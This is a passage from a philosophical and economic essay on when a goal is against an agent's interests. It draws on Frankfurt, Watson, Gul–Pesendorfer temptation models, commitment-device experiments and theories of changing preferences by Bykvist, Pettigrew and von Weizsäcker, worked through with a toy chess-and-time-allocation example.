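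A critic can object that this reasoning is circular. If we decide that Robin suffered no harm and then set the default low enough to get that result, the definition only repeats our judgment. We could make it fit any other set of intuitions about such cases in the same way, so its agreement with ours is no evidence for it.

The criticism applies to some examples more than others. To find the default for tipping, we can observe what customers usually do and ask how much of a waiter's income comes from tips. Someone with no opinion about harm could collect this evidence, so the default is independent of the verdict, though we still need a reason to think that custom is the right thing to look at. In the dispute about euthanasia, it is hard to see what similar evidence would be. People will choose a default worse than death if they think that death was a release, and a better one if they think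 it was a harm. The definition may still help two people see that they agree about the causes and the patient's suffering and differ only about the default, but it does not give either of them a reason to change position.

An agent judging its own goals can choose a baseline better from the wording of its question than from custom. The time other people spend on chess does not determine what this agent could expect of its day, and the agent's own habits may be what it is questioning. A player who asks whether chess is against his interests should compare his life with one without chess, while a player who asks whether he plays too much should compare his day with one that contains less chess. Neither choice is circular, because neither depends on the result of the comparison.

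This rules out the six-hour habit and the all-chess day as answers to the first question, but it still leaves more than one baseline. As in the closed club case, a day without chess can mean the best such day the agent could have had or the day it would really have had. The best day is a fair test of what the agent's means allow, but the day it would really have had is a better guide for an agent that knows its own weaknesses and is deciding whether to quit. If the two baselines lead to different conclusions, the agent could benefit from giving up chess, but only if it also changed how it spends the rest of its time.

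### Leaving alone and leaving together

An agent's life without a goal can also depend on whether other people still have that goal. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 1,000 college students. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how the students would value deactivating all participating students' accounts at their university, including their own. The answers had real stakes because the researchers could put them into effect. The table gives the average amounts from the working paper.

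| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users required to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |

A TikTok account is worth $59 a month to the average user if other students' use of the platform doesn't change. Compared with a month in which the other students are off the platform too, the average user is $28 worse off with TikTok. Part of the explanation is that a person who leaves alone misses what everyone else is doing, so the platform lowers the welfare of people who don't use it. A high price for leaving may therefore reflect the harm of being left out more than the benefit of taking part.

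These amounts are valuations, so they are subject to the earlier doubts about whether people correctly predict what will make them happy. They also come from students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than other people's do, and the averages don't show that some users would be sorry to see the platform go. But the two rows would still contrast if the valuations were imperfect measures of welfare. For example, if students exaggerated both amounts, the amounts would still have opposite signs.

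Comparing everyone staying with everyone leaving is the kind of comparison Barry recommended, since it treats all the students alike. In his example of a law against assault, each person is better off if nobody may attack anyone, although someone who was the only one to give up self-defence would be worse off. A single student, however, cannot make everybody leave for a month. Keeping her account is in her interests compared with anything else she can bring about by herself, at least by her own valuation, so she can consistently use TikTok every day and vote to close it.

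## Goals the agent would choose to be rid of

The student who would vote to close TikTok may not mind wanting to use it, but other people wish they did not have a particular desire. A chess player may long for the next game and also wish the longing would go away. This suggests that a goal is against an agent's interests if the agent would rather not have it, or would rather not be moved by it. This standard relies on the agent's own preferences, but not on the goal being tested. Under it, a goal may or may not be against the agent's interests, because people are glad to have some of their desires and sorry to have others.

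### Three addicts

The best-known account of wanting to want something is part of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will and personhood, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. A person's will is the desire that actually moves him to act. If he wants a particular desire to be his will, he has a second-order volition.

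A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can know what it is like. He may also arrange things so that he can never satisfy the craving. People who want to be rid of a goal can differ in a similar way. One chess player might be content to keep longing for games as long as he stopped playing, while another might be content to keep playing if he could stop thinking about chess at the office.

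Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving, struggles against it and always loses. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may want both to take the drug and to avoid it, and he may plan cleverly to get it, but he does not care which desire moves him.

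The proposed definition counts the craving as against the unwilling addict's interests but not the willing addict's, and it leaves the wanton's case undecided. Yet the drug may be ruining all three men's health at the same rate. Frankfurt counts young children and animals as wantons, and some of their desires plainly harm them. A dog that loves chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, has no view about whether to love it. We could ask what the dog or the wanton would want after reflecting on its desires, but then we need something like Railton's better-informed counterpart, which brings in the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati found in such theories.

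The definition also fails for people who do reflect. Suppose Overvold's father, as he prepares to die for his sons' education, is afraid and wishes he could lose his desire to live. The definition then implies that this desire is against his interests, although acting on it would have given him a long and satisfying life. Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and on any basis or none. Someone can want to lose a desire because it harms him, because it harms others or because his neighbours laugh at it. We could count only the people who want to lose a desire because it is bad for them, but that would make the definition circular.

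Even so, the unwilling addict has a complaint that the other two lack. He is frustrated at being a helpless bystander to the force that moves him, and Frankfurt thinks people value free will partly because they want to avoid this frustration. A desire theory of well-being can count the frustration as a loss, whatever else the drug does to him.

### Whether a higher-order desire has more authority

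Counting the frustration as a loss treats the second-order volition as one desire among many, whereas the proposed definition lets that volition alone decide whether the goal is against the agent's interests. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why it should have this authority. A second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding it to a conflict just adds another competing desire. A person might also not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton with respect to those desires. If a chess player wants to play, wants not to want to play, and wants to stop being so hard on himself about it, we can't tell from the level of each desire which one represents his own position.

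Frankfurt recognized that someone could keep forming desires of ever higher orders. He replied that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to form desires of a still higher order. If the decisive commitment is what matters, it is something other than a higher-order desire, and a person could just as well commit directly to a course of action.

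Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He compared the person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once he is confident that more checking would give the same answer. This explains why stopping is not arbitrary, but it is less helpful for judging a goal. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it, and we have not yet found what would make the chess player's answer correct.

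In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it. Being satisfied means having no interest in changing one's condition. This requires no further desire, so it doesn't start a regress. Rostbøll accepts that this may solve the regress, but objects that a person satisfied with the harmony of his desires comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton. Satisfaction is also a poor test of what is in a person's interests. A man who has played chess every night for thirty years may have no interest in changing because he has given up hope of anything else.

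Watson distinguishes what a person desires from what he values. A person's values are the ends and principles that he would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as part of a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson thinks that people usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that the answer gives them a reason to want one desire to prevail over another. If he is right, a second-order volition has authority when it reflects a judgment about what is worthwhile.

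On Watson's account, a chess player acts against his own values when he thinks his friends matter more but plays anyway. He is not necessarily worse off, because a person's conception of a good life can include duties to others, as the father's does, and can be mistaken. Watson contrasts a celibate, who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence, with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining. If the second man is wrong about the devil, he would choose to be rid of a desire that might have made his life better.

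### Choosing a smaller menu

Economists study the wish to avoid temptation through choices people make before the temptation arrives. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the temptation. In their model, an agent first chooses a menu (a set of options) and later picks one option from it.

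An agent who is never tempted values a menu by its best option. If she prefers menu A to menu B, adding B's options to A makes no difference to her. Gul and Pesendorfer allow the additions to make her worse off, but only within limits. Their axiom, set betweenness, requires that:

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and A ∪ B is the menu that contains all the options in A and B. The combined menu can be worse than the better of A and B, but not worse than both.

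Their other axioms are completeness and transitivity, continuity, and independence, all adapted to menus of lotteries. They prove that an agent's ranking of menus satisfies all of these axioms exactly when two expected-utility functions, u and v, give each menu this value:

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

The function u ranks the options when the agent is committed to a single one, and v measures how tempting they are. When the agent finally chooses, she picks the option with the highest u + v. If more tempting options are available, self-control lowers her utility by the difference in v between the most tempting one and the one she picks.

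Suppose a salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 3. The table shows how the results depend on how tempting the burger is.

| Menu | Burger has a v of 1 | Burger has a v of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Eats salad, value 5 | Eats salad, value 5 |
| Salad and burger | Eats salad, value 4 | Eats burger, value 3 |
| Burger only | Eats burger, value 3 | Eats burger, value 3 |

With the milder temptation, she eats the salad, because its u + v is 5 and the burger's is 4. Subtracting the highest v on the menu, which is 1, leaves 4. With the stronger temptation, she eats the burger, because its u + v is now 7. Subtracting the highest v, which is now 4, leaves 3.

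When the temptation is mild, she eats salad whether or not the burger is on the menu. Her preference for the salad-only menu shows that having the burger available makes her worse off, which her lunches alone would not reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer prove more generally that an agent exercises self-control at a menu exactly when she would strictly prefer some smaller menu from which she would make the same final choice.

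Set betweenness excludes some familiar kinds of temptation, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) criticise it for this in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*. For example, a man who wants to read in the evening may not know whether he will crave chess or television. He may think a room with books, a chessboard and a television is worse than a room with books and only one of the other two, because he is more likely to be tempted when both are there. The axiom does not allow the room with both temptations to be worse than each of the other rooms. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may be random or may build up as options are added, but they leave these cases out to keep their model close to the standard one.

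### Losing from chess while playing the right amount

In the model, an agent can be worse off for having a chessboard even if it plays for exactly the best amount of time. Suppose the agent with nine hours can play chess for zero, one or four hours, and divides the rest of its time equally between research and friendship. Let u be the total of all its goals with the original weights, which is 8.485, 9 and 8.325 for the three options respectively. Let v be k times the square root of the hours of chess, where k measures how tempting the game is, so v is 0, k and 2k.

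If k is below 0.675, the agent plays for one hour and the day is worth 9 + k − 2k = 9 − k, because the agent has to resist the longer session. Without a board, the day would be worth 8.485.

| k | Hours played | Value with a board | Compared with no board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 8.7 | +0.215 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8.4 | −0.085 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.325 | −0.161 |

In the middle row, the agent divides its time perfectly and still loses. The all-goals inequality does not rule this out, because it assumes that an option the agent does not take does the agent no harm. Resisting takes no time in the model, so the loss is not an opportunity cost either.

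However, the agent would do even better at a club that closed after an hour. It would not have to resist a longer session, and its day would be worth 9 at any of these values of k. So the agent's preference for having no board over having one all day does not show that it would be better off without any chess, since it may object only to the four-hour session.

Choosing a smaller menu also differs from choosing to lose the desire. If the woman stopped craving burgers, so that the burger's v fell to 0, the menu with both dishes would be worth 5, the same as the salad-only menu. But losing an appetite can change what a person has reason to value. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and that most of us would be uneasy about swapping hunger and meals for tasteless capsules. So the woman can avoid burgers at lunch without wishing she had never liked them.

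### Experiments on the demand for commitment

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who would remove a temptation even though they expected to resist it. In a New York University laboratory, 120 participants each wrote down a strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised. The participants then had to spend 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments they entered the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

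Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and the choice of whether to read it. Half the time, the experimenter gave them the choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise a random draw decided, with better odds for the menus they had ranked higher. This let Toussaert observe what participants did with the choice even when they had preferred not to have it.

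| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ranked no access first, the choice second and guaranteed access last | 43 of 120 (35.8%) |
| Share expected if everyone had ranked at random | 7.7% |
| Had that ranking after Toussaert took willingness to pay into account | 28 of 120 (23.3%) |
| Ranked no access first and the other two menus equal, as if sure to give in | 2.5% |
| Read the story, among the 43 who received the choice | 1 of 27 |
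| Read the story, among everyone else who received the choice | 15 of 60 |

Only one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story, so fear of giving in probably does not explain their ranking. If they had been given the choice without first ranking the menus, they would have looked like people with no interest in the story.

The evidence that resisting the story hurt performance is weaker. Among participants without access to the story, 51.7% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32.2% of those who could choose whether to read it. Participants' preferences affected which menu they got, and when Toussaert controlled for this, the gap was about 19 percentage points and only marginally significant. She warns that the experiment was too small to reliably detect small differences in performance.

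The temptation was also mild. The 43 were willing to give up only 14 cents on average to have no access instead of the choice. Toussaert cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of participants wanted to commit themselves when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents. Someone who accepts a free restriction may only slightly prefer it, or may think the experimenter wants them to accept it.

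Field experiments use larger stakes. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or amount they had set. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among all clients offered the account than in the control group. Those who opened an account restricted their own future choices, and the restriction seems to have helped them save. But some may have wanted to protect the money from relatives rather than from their own temptations, and most of those offered the account declined it.

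Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues (2022) found a more serious problem in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 gym members. They offered contracts that could cost people money if they missed a target but could never earn them anything extra. Many people accepted contracts to go to the gym more often, and these contracts increased attendance. But about half of them also accepted contracts to go less often. It is hard to believe that so many people wanted to be rid of both the desire to stay at home and the desire to exercise. The researchers attribute part of the demand to noise in how people valued the contracts, and part to mistaken beliefs about their own self-control. Demand fell when participants received information that made them more aware of their self-control problems.

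Some such choices are still meaningful. Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) found that many cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, gave up money so that their payments would depend on staying sober. Giving up money is better evidence of a real preference than accepting a free offer. But Carrera and colleagues show that we should at least check whether a person would also accept the opposite commitment.

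Commitments can also fail, leaving people worse off for trying to restrain a desire even when they are right that it is bad for them. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied a savings plan in the Philippines that let people set their own penalty for missing payments. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted, apparently because many had chosen a penalty too small to make them save. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Laura Derksen and colleagues found that most of the men in Malawi who put down money to commit themselves to an HIV test lost the money, while ordinary appointments more than doubled testing rates.

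### Which choice to trust

A choice of menu can show that a goal is against an agent's interests only if that choice is a better guide to those interests than the later choice from the menu. Bernheim and Rangel's doubts about ranking the noon plan above the evening game apply here too. In *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, Jawwad Noor (2011) adds that a person may already be tempted when she chooses the menu. If she is hungry when she picks a restaurant, she may choose one that serves burgers because she craves a burger. Her choice then shows no wish to avoid temptation, even if she has a stronger craving than the woman who books the vegetarian restaurant.

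Noor suggests looking at choices about the more distant future, assuming that temptation weakens with distance. We would ask the woman today where she wants to eat next month. This should work for cravings that last a few hours, but a chess player may long for a tournament a year away. The method also faces the earlier worry that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close.

Gul and Pesendorfer note that, for people who always give in to temptation, their model predicts the same behaviour as an older one by Robert Strotz, in which a person's preferences change over time. The models differ on whether removing the temptation makes the person better off. In Strotz's model, the woman's morning self wants salad and her lunchtime self wants a burger, so taking the burger off the menu helps one and hurts the other, and is never a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she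 has the same preferences throughout and is unambiguously better off without the burger.

The models make different predictions about people who resist temptation, since Strotz's leaves no room for self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, present this as an advantage of a model with consistent preferences, and Toussaert's participants fit such a model better than they fit Strotz's. But a model can predict choices well without showing which of those choices to use as a standard of welfare. To conclude that the burger makes the woman worse off, we still have to assume that her morning ranking of menus measures her welfare.

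One argument for that assumption is that a desire can distort judgment while it lasts. Watson describes desires that make their object seem worthwhile only for as long as the person has them. In a cool moment, the person regrets having been influenced and thinks he should guard against them. Suppose that at noon and again the next morning, the chess player disapproves of his long evenings of chess, and that he approves of them only when the board is in front of him. His judgment the next morning supports the noon plan, and he makes it knowing what the evening was like. That is a better reason to trust the plan than the fact that he made it first. His memory may mislead him, though, especially if he won the last game.

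The argument is limited, as Watson also recognises, because someone who is free of a desire may be a poor judge of its worth. A person who had never felt hunger could not fully understand why others value a good dinner. For the same reason, it is hard to judge a goal before acquiring it. A workaholic might resolve at noon to spend the evening alone in an office without a telephone, because he knows he will want to join his friends if they call. He chooses the smaller menu, pays for the room and approves of his decision the next morning. By every test in this section, his desire to see his friends is against his interests, yet most people would think he needs his friends more than the extra evening of work.

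## When the agent's goals change

A person's view of whether taking up chess was a mistake may change after he takes it up. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, holds that we must use a person's own concept of the good to judge whether he lived prudently. But Bricker adds that this concept changes over a lifetime, so we still have to decide which version to use.

There are four simple rules for judging whether acquiring or losing a goal makes an agent better or worse off. We can evaluate the change using the goals the agent has before it, or the goals it has afterwards. We can also evaluate it both ways, and either give a verdict only when the two results match or combine them into a single score.

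Suppose the agent with nine hours at first cares only about research and friendship, then acquires the chess goal. Its best day now includes an hour of chess. Its old best day scores 8.485 by either set of goals. The new one scores 8 by the old goals, a loss of 0.485, and 9 by the new goals, a gain of 0.515. If the agent instead starts with the chess goal and loses it, the change in its best day is a loss of 0.515 by its old goals, which include chess, and a gain of 0.485 by its new ones.

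The two inequalities from the start of the inquiry guarantee the same pattern for any goal, as long as the agent plans perfectly and its options stay the same. A change never counts as a gain under the old-goals rule or as a loss under the new-goals rule, so no change counts as a gain under both rules or as a loss under both.

More verdicts become possible if the new goal affects how much time the agent has:

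| Effect of acquiring the chess goal | By the old goals | By the new goals | If both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on available time | −0.485 | +0.515 | No verdict |
| Agent gets up two hours earlier | +0.359 | +1.465 | Gain |
| Agent loses two hours to distraction | −1.430 | −0.548 | Loss |

### Judging by the old goals

The old-goals rule fits the ordinary idea that people make decisions based on what they value now. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues find that an agent's ability to alter its own utility function is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of altering itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. Such an agent follows the old-goals rule, so it has no reason to adopt a goal that would make it serve its present goals less well.

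The rule is less attractive for people, because it seems to forbid growth. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes his long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, and as a parent he would have less of it. But he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child even more. If he judged parenthood only by his present values, he would give no weight to the values he would have as a parent.

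One can reply that people's present goals often include a wish to change. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. If we count this second-order desire, the old-goals rule can justify his spending time with a more light-hearted friend. But the rule justifies only growth that a person already wants, and some people come to love things they had no wish to love.

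The rule also has trouble with changes that will happen anyway. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month to get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so his present taste for thrills seems a poor reason to pay.

A defender of the old-goals rule can answer that Erik wants thrills only for as long as he enjoys them. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) makes a similar distinction, which he credits to Parfit, between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not. A person's ideals are usually of the second kind. For example, someone who now wants to be honest in old age wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then. The old-goals rule is therefore more plausible for ideals than for tastes.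 To apply it to chess, we would need to know whether the player now wants to play in ten years' time even if he no longer likes the game by then.

### Judging by the new goals

Pettigrew's case of Deborah shows that a common defence of a choice, "I'll be glad I made it", can support a bad one. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthier child she could have had. Under the new-goals rule, conceiving now would then be the right choice, although nearly everyone would advise her to wait.

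Later approval of a choice is weak evidence when the choice produced the approval. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raise this problem for a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the person nudged judges it to be so. Nudges steer people's choices without forcing them. As Pettigrew explains, a nudge that changes someone's values may pass the test afterwards only because of that change.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about a similar process. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster argues that we should not measure people's welfare by wants that have shrunk to fit their opportunities. Suppose our player's chess club closes, and within a month he thinks chess is a waste of time. By his new goals, his present days are worth 8.485 and his old ones 8, so the closure made him better off. By his old goals, it made him worse off by 0.515.

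Losing the club was a misfortune, but once it had closed, losing the desire to play may have spared him years of brooding. Elster distinguishes a person who deliberately adjusts his desires to what is possible from one whose desires adjust without his noticing. He also distinguishes sour grapes from learning, since someone who gives up chess after discovering that he dislikes competition has learned something about himself. These distinctions help us decide which later wants to trust, but they depend on how the wants arose, which the new-goals rule ignores.

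Another problem is that the new goals can depend on what the agent chooses. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever he chooses. He also imagines someone who will want to be unmarried if he marries and married if he doesn't. If we judge each choice by the preferences that follow it, we approve of both careers and condemn both marrying and staying single. The philosopher also couldn't use this test to deliberate, because he would have to know which career he was going to choose before he could tell which was better.

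### When both sets of goals agree

Bykvist argues that even agreement between the earlier and later selves can be misleading, though it seems a safe standard because neither self can complain. In the table, a positive number means that a woman favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral.

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
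| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer life 1 whichever life she led. But she would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it, and glad of life 2 if she led that instead. Bykvist thinks it would be strange to conclude that life 1 is better for her.

The agreement rule can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose she could lead any of three lives, and would rank them, from best to worst, 3, 1, 2 in life 1; 1, 2, 3 in life 2; and 2, 3, 1 in life 3. She prefers life 1 to life 2 in both of those lives, so the rule ranks life 1 above life 2. In the same way, it ranks life 2 above life 3, and life 3 above life 1. The rule therefore gives her no best choice, even though each of her rankings is consistent.

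Bykvist proposes that we compare the attitudes she would have to each life if she were leading it. In the table, we would compare 0 with 6, the numbers on the diagonal, and conclude that life 2 is better. He reaches the same conclusion about prudent choice in an earlier article, *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), where he argues that how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. He applies the rule to attitudes towards whole lives, so the 6 should already account for any regret she would feel in life 2.

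Bykvist's rule differs from the new-goals rule because it judges the life without the new goal by the goals the agent would have in that life. For ordinary chess, the two rules give the same answer, a gain of 0.515. They give different answers for the agent described earlier that minds each hour by which its chess falls short of four. The new-goals rule still gives a gain of 0.515, because an agent with that goal is better off playing for an hour than not playing. Under Bykvist's rule, we compare the agent's total of 7 with the 8.485 of an agent that never wanted to play, so acquiring the goal is a loss of 1.485.

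Bykvist's rule requires us to compare the strength of attitudes between different possible selves. A critic could say that the woman in life 2 is just more enthusiastic about everything, since she would also give life 1 a higher score. Bykvist has to hold that her greater enthusiasm is a real benefit and not just a more generous way of scoring. The rule would also favour a treatment that made someone love a dull and lonely life. He assumes that the attitudes are rational, autonomous and properly informed, which may exclude that treatment, but whether it does depends largely on what makes an attitude autonomous.

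### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

If each life is judged by the desires it contains, adding desires that are easy to satisfy seems to improve it. Derek Parfit tests this implication with an addiction case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to give you an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The rest of your life will go on as before.

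A theory that adds up satisfactions, as Heathwood's does, seems to imply that you should accept the injections. If satisfying each morning's desire adds 10 to your welfare, a year of injections adds 3,650. But most people think the addiction would do them no good.

We could reply that only frustration counts. Christoph Fehige defends a view of this kind, on which creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off than before. The addiction then adds nothing as long as the supply lasts. But the view also counts against goals that have nothing to do with addiction. Suppose we measure frustration in the nine-hour example as the gap between what each goal gets and what it would get from all nine hours. Without chess, the gaps for research and friendship add up to 3.515. With chess, the three gaps add up to 6, so the agent is worse off for taking it up. The agent would do better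 still to give up research as well and spend all nine hours on friendship, which would leave no frustration. By this standard, falling in love can never be a gain in itself, and anything about it that goes wrong is a loss.

Parfit himself suggests counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You may satisfy thousands of local desires for the drug and still prefer, on the whole, a life without it. This gives the right result in his case, and it doesn't imply that love is bad for people, since they are often glad to have their lives changed by it. But global desires can change too. If the drug also made you glad to be an addict, we would have to choose between the global desires you had before and after the first injection, which is the choice the four rules were supposed to settle.

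Bykvist suggests distinguishing between preferring something and having a positive attitude to it. He prefers not having a headache to having one, but he feels neutral about not having one and negative about having one. Giving him a desire to avoid headaches would therefore do him no good, even if he always satisfied it. If the addict is similarly neutral about the injection and only dislikes going without it, the addiction does him no good either. Love and friendship can still be benefits because people have positive attitudes to them. However, an addict who learned to love his injections would be a problem for this reply too.

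### Chains of improvement

Many goals change gradually, so an agent could judge each small change by the tastes it has at that moment. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist C. Christian von Weizsäcker asks when a series of such judgments gives a consistent idea of progress. In his model, what a person consumes in one period forms his tastes in the next. A move from consuming x to consuming y is an improvement if the person prefers y to x by the tastes that x formed, and a series of such moves is an improvement sequence.

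His central condition is that tastes are adaptive, meaning that someone who prefers y by the tastes formed under x also prefers y by the tastes formed under y. He acknowledges that this is closely related to Elster's sour grapes, but he uses "adaptive" for a general tendency to value something more when one has it.

The condition is easy to apply when there are only two options. In the Oxford and Sweden example, the person comes to prefer whichever career he takes, so his tastes are adaptive. Neither move is an improvement, so no chain of improvements can lead away from a career and back again. In the marriage example, the person comes to prefer the state he is not in. Marrying is an improvement, and so is divorcing afterwards, so he could repeat the cycle forever, improving at each step but returning to where he started. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005)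 calls such tastes "anti-adaptive".

When there are more options, adaptive tastes are not enough to rule out circles. The table shows how two chess players rank the options, from best to worst. Their rankings differ only after they have played a lot.

| Tastes formed by | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| No chess | A little, none, a lot | A little, none, a lot |
| A little chess | A lot, a little, none | A lot, a little, none |
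| A lot of chess | A lot, a little, none | None, a lot, a little |

Both players have adaptive tastes. The first starts to play a little, then plays a lot and keeps doing so. The second does the same, but then gives up the game in disgust and is soon tempted to play a little again. Von Weizsäcker uses the second pattern, with options A, B and C, to show that his result needs further assumptions.

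There is a short proof for a special case. Suppose we can compare utilities under different tastes, and that a person always gets the most from an option when he has the tastes it forms. Write U(x; q) for the utility of x under tastes q, and q(x) for the tastes formed by x. If moving from x to y is an improvement, then:

U(x; q(x)) < U(y; q(x)) ≤ U(y; q(y))

The first step holds because the move is an improvement, and the second because the tastes formed by y suit y best. Each move therefore raises the utility of what the person has, judged by the tastes that having it forms, so no series of such moves can return to its start. This utility is very close to the quantity Bykvist compares.

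Von Weizsäcker's general theorems don't require comparable utilities. For two goods, he proves that adaptive tastes rule out circles under three assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, having more of every good must always be better, and indifference curves for different tastes must cross at most once unless they are identical. For more than two goods, he adds a condition that lets a detour be replaced by a more direct route. A second theorem assumes that there are no circles and that, on any fixed budget, the person eventually settles on the same choice whatever tastes he began with. Together with continuity and more being better, this gives a function V such that:

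V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y

V does not depend on the person's current tastes, and it describes what he will buy in the long run, once his tastes have adjusted. The summary of von Weizsäcker (2014), *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if tastes are adaptive, but the proofs also need the other assumptions.

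V shows only that a person could get from one option to another by steps he would approve of at the time. It ranks options but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. It also doesn't cover a person whose final habits depend on where he started, who may get stuck at an option that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The 2005 proof relies on continuity, so it does not work if goods come only in whole units.

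To treat V as a measure of welfare, we must also accept von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom. It holds that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying put, even when they know their tastes will change. He considers this a weak assumption, but the first chess player gives a reason to doubt it. Before he starts, he prefers no chess to a lot of chess. If he knew that one game a week would lead to four hours a night, he might reasonably refuse the first game. V still ranks a lot of chess above none, because he would approve of each step when he took it. People can acquire a ruinous habit through such steps, as well as a love of music.

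### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's solution is to give every self some say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short summary of his view, he suggests treating a person who faces such a choice as a collective of selves with different values. For each way things might turn out, we take a weighted average of how his past, present and future selves would value it:

combined utility = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ, where the weights α add up to 1

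The person then chooses the option with the highest expected combined utility. He calculates the probabilities from his present beliefs alone, because they already reflect what he has learned.

In the nine-hour example, let α be the total weight of the selves with the old goals. If the agent takes up chess, the combined utility is 8α + 9(1 − α), or 9 − α. If it doesn't, its goals never change and every self gives the day 8.485, so taking up chess is a gain if α is less than 0.515. With one present and one future self of equal weight, the gain is 0.015. If we add a past self with the same weight, taking up chess becomes a loss of 0.152. If we instead divide the future into ten yearly selves with equal weights, it becomes a clear gain.

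The rule can approve some changes and condemn others, which is an advantage over the first two rules. But its verdict on chess depends almost entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to setting them. One of his examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. If her past selves count as much as her present self, she may have to join a band against her current wishes, merely because she wanted to for so long.

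Bykvist's argument also counts against giving the present self much weight. Pettigrew's character Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating, but the job would change her values, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. By Bykvist's rule, she should join the police. On Pettigrew's account, her present dislike of police work could easily outweigh that small advantage. Pettigrew can reply that Aneri is the one deciding, and that her present values are as much hers as her later ones.

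Averaging also requires a common scale. Pettigrew compares averaging without one to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. One method he examines is the zero-one rule, whose weaknesses we discussed when we applied it to goals. The rule also gives every self the same range, so it can't represent one self caring more about everything than another does, though a person may change in that way.

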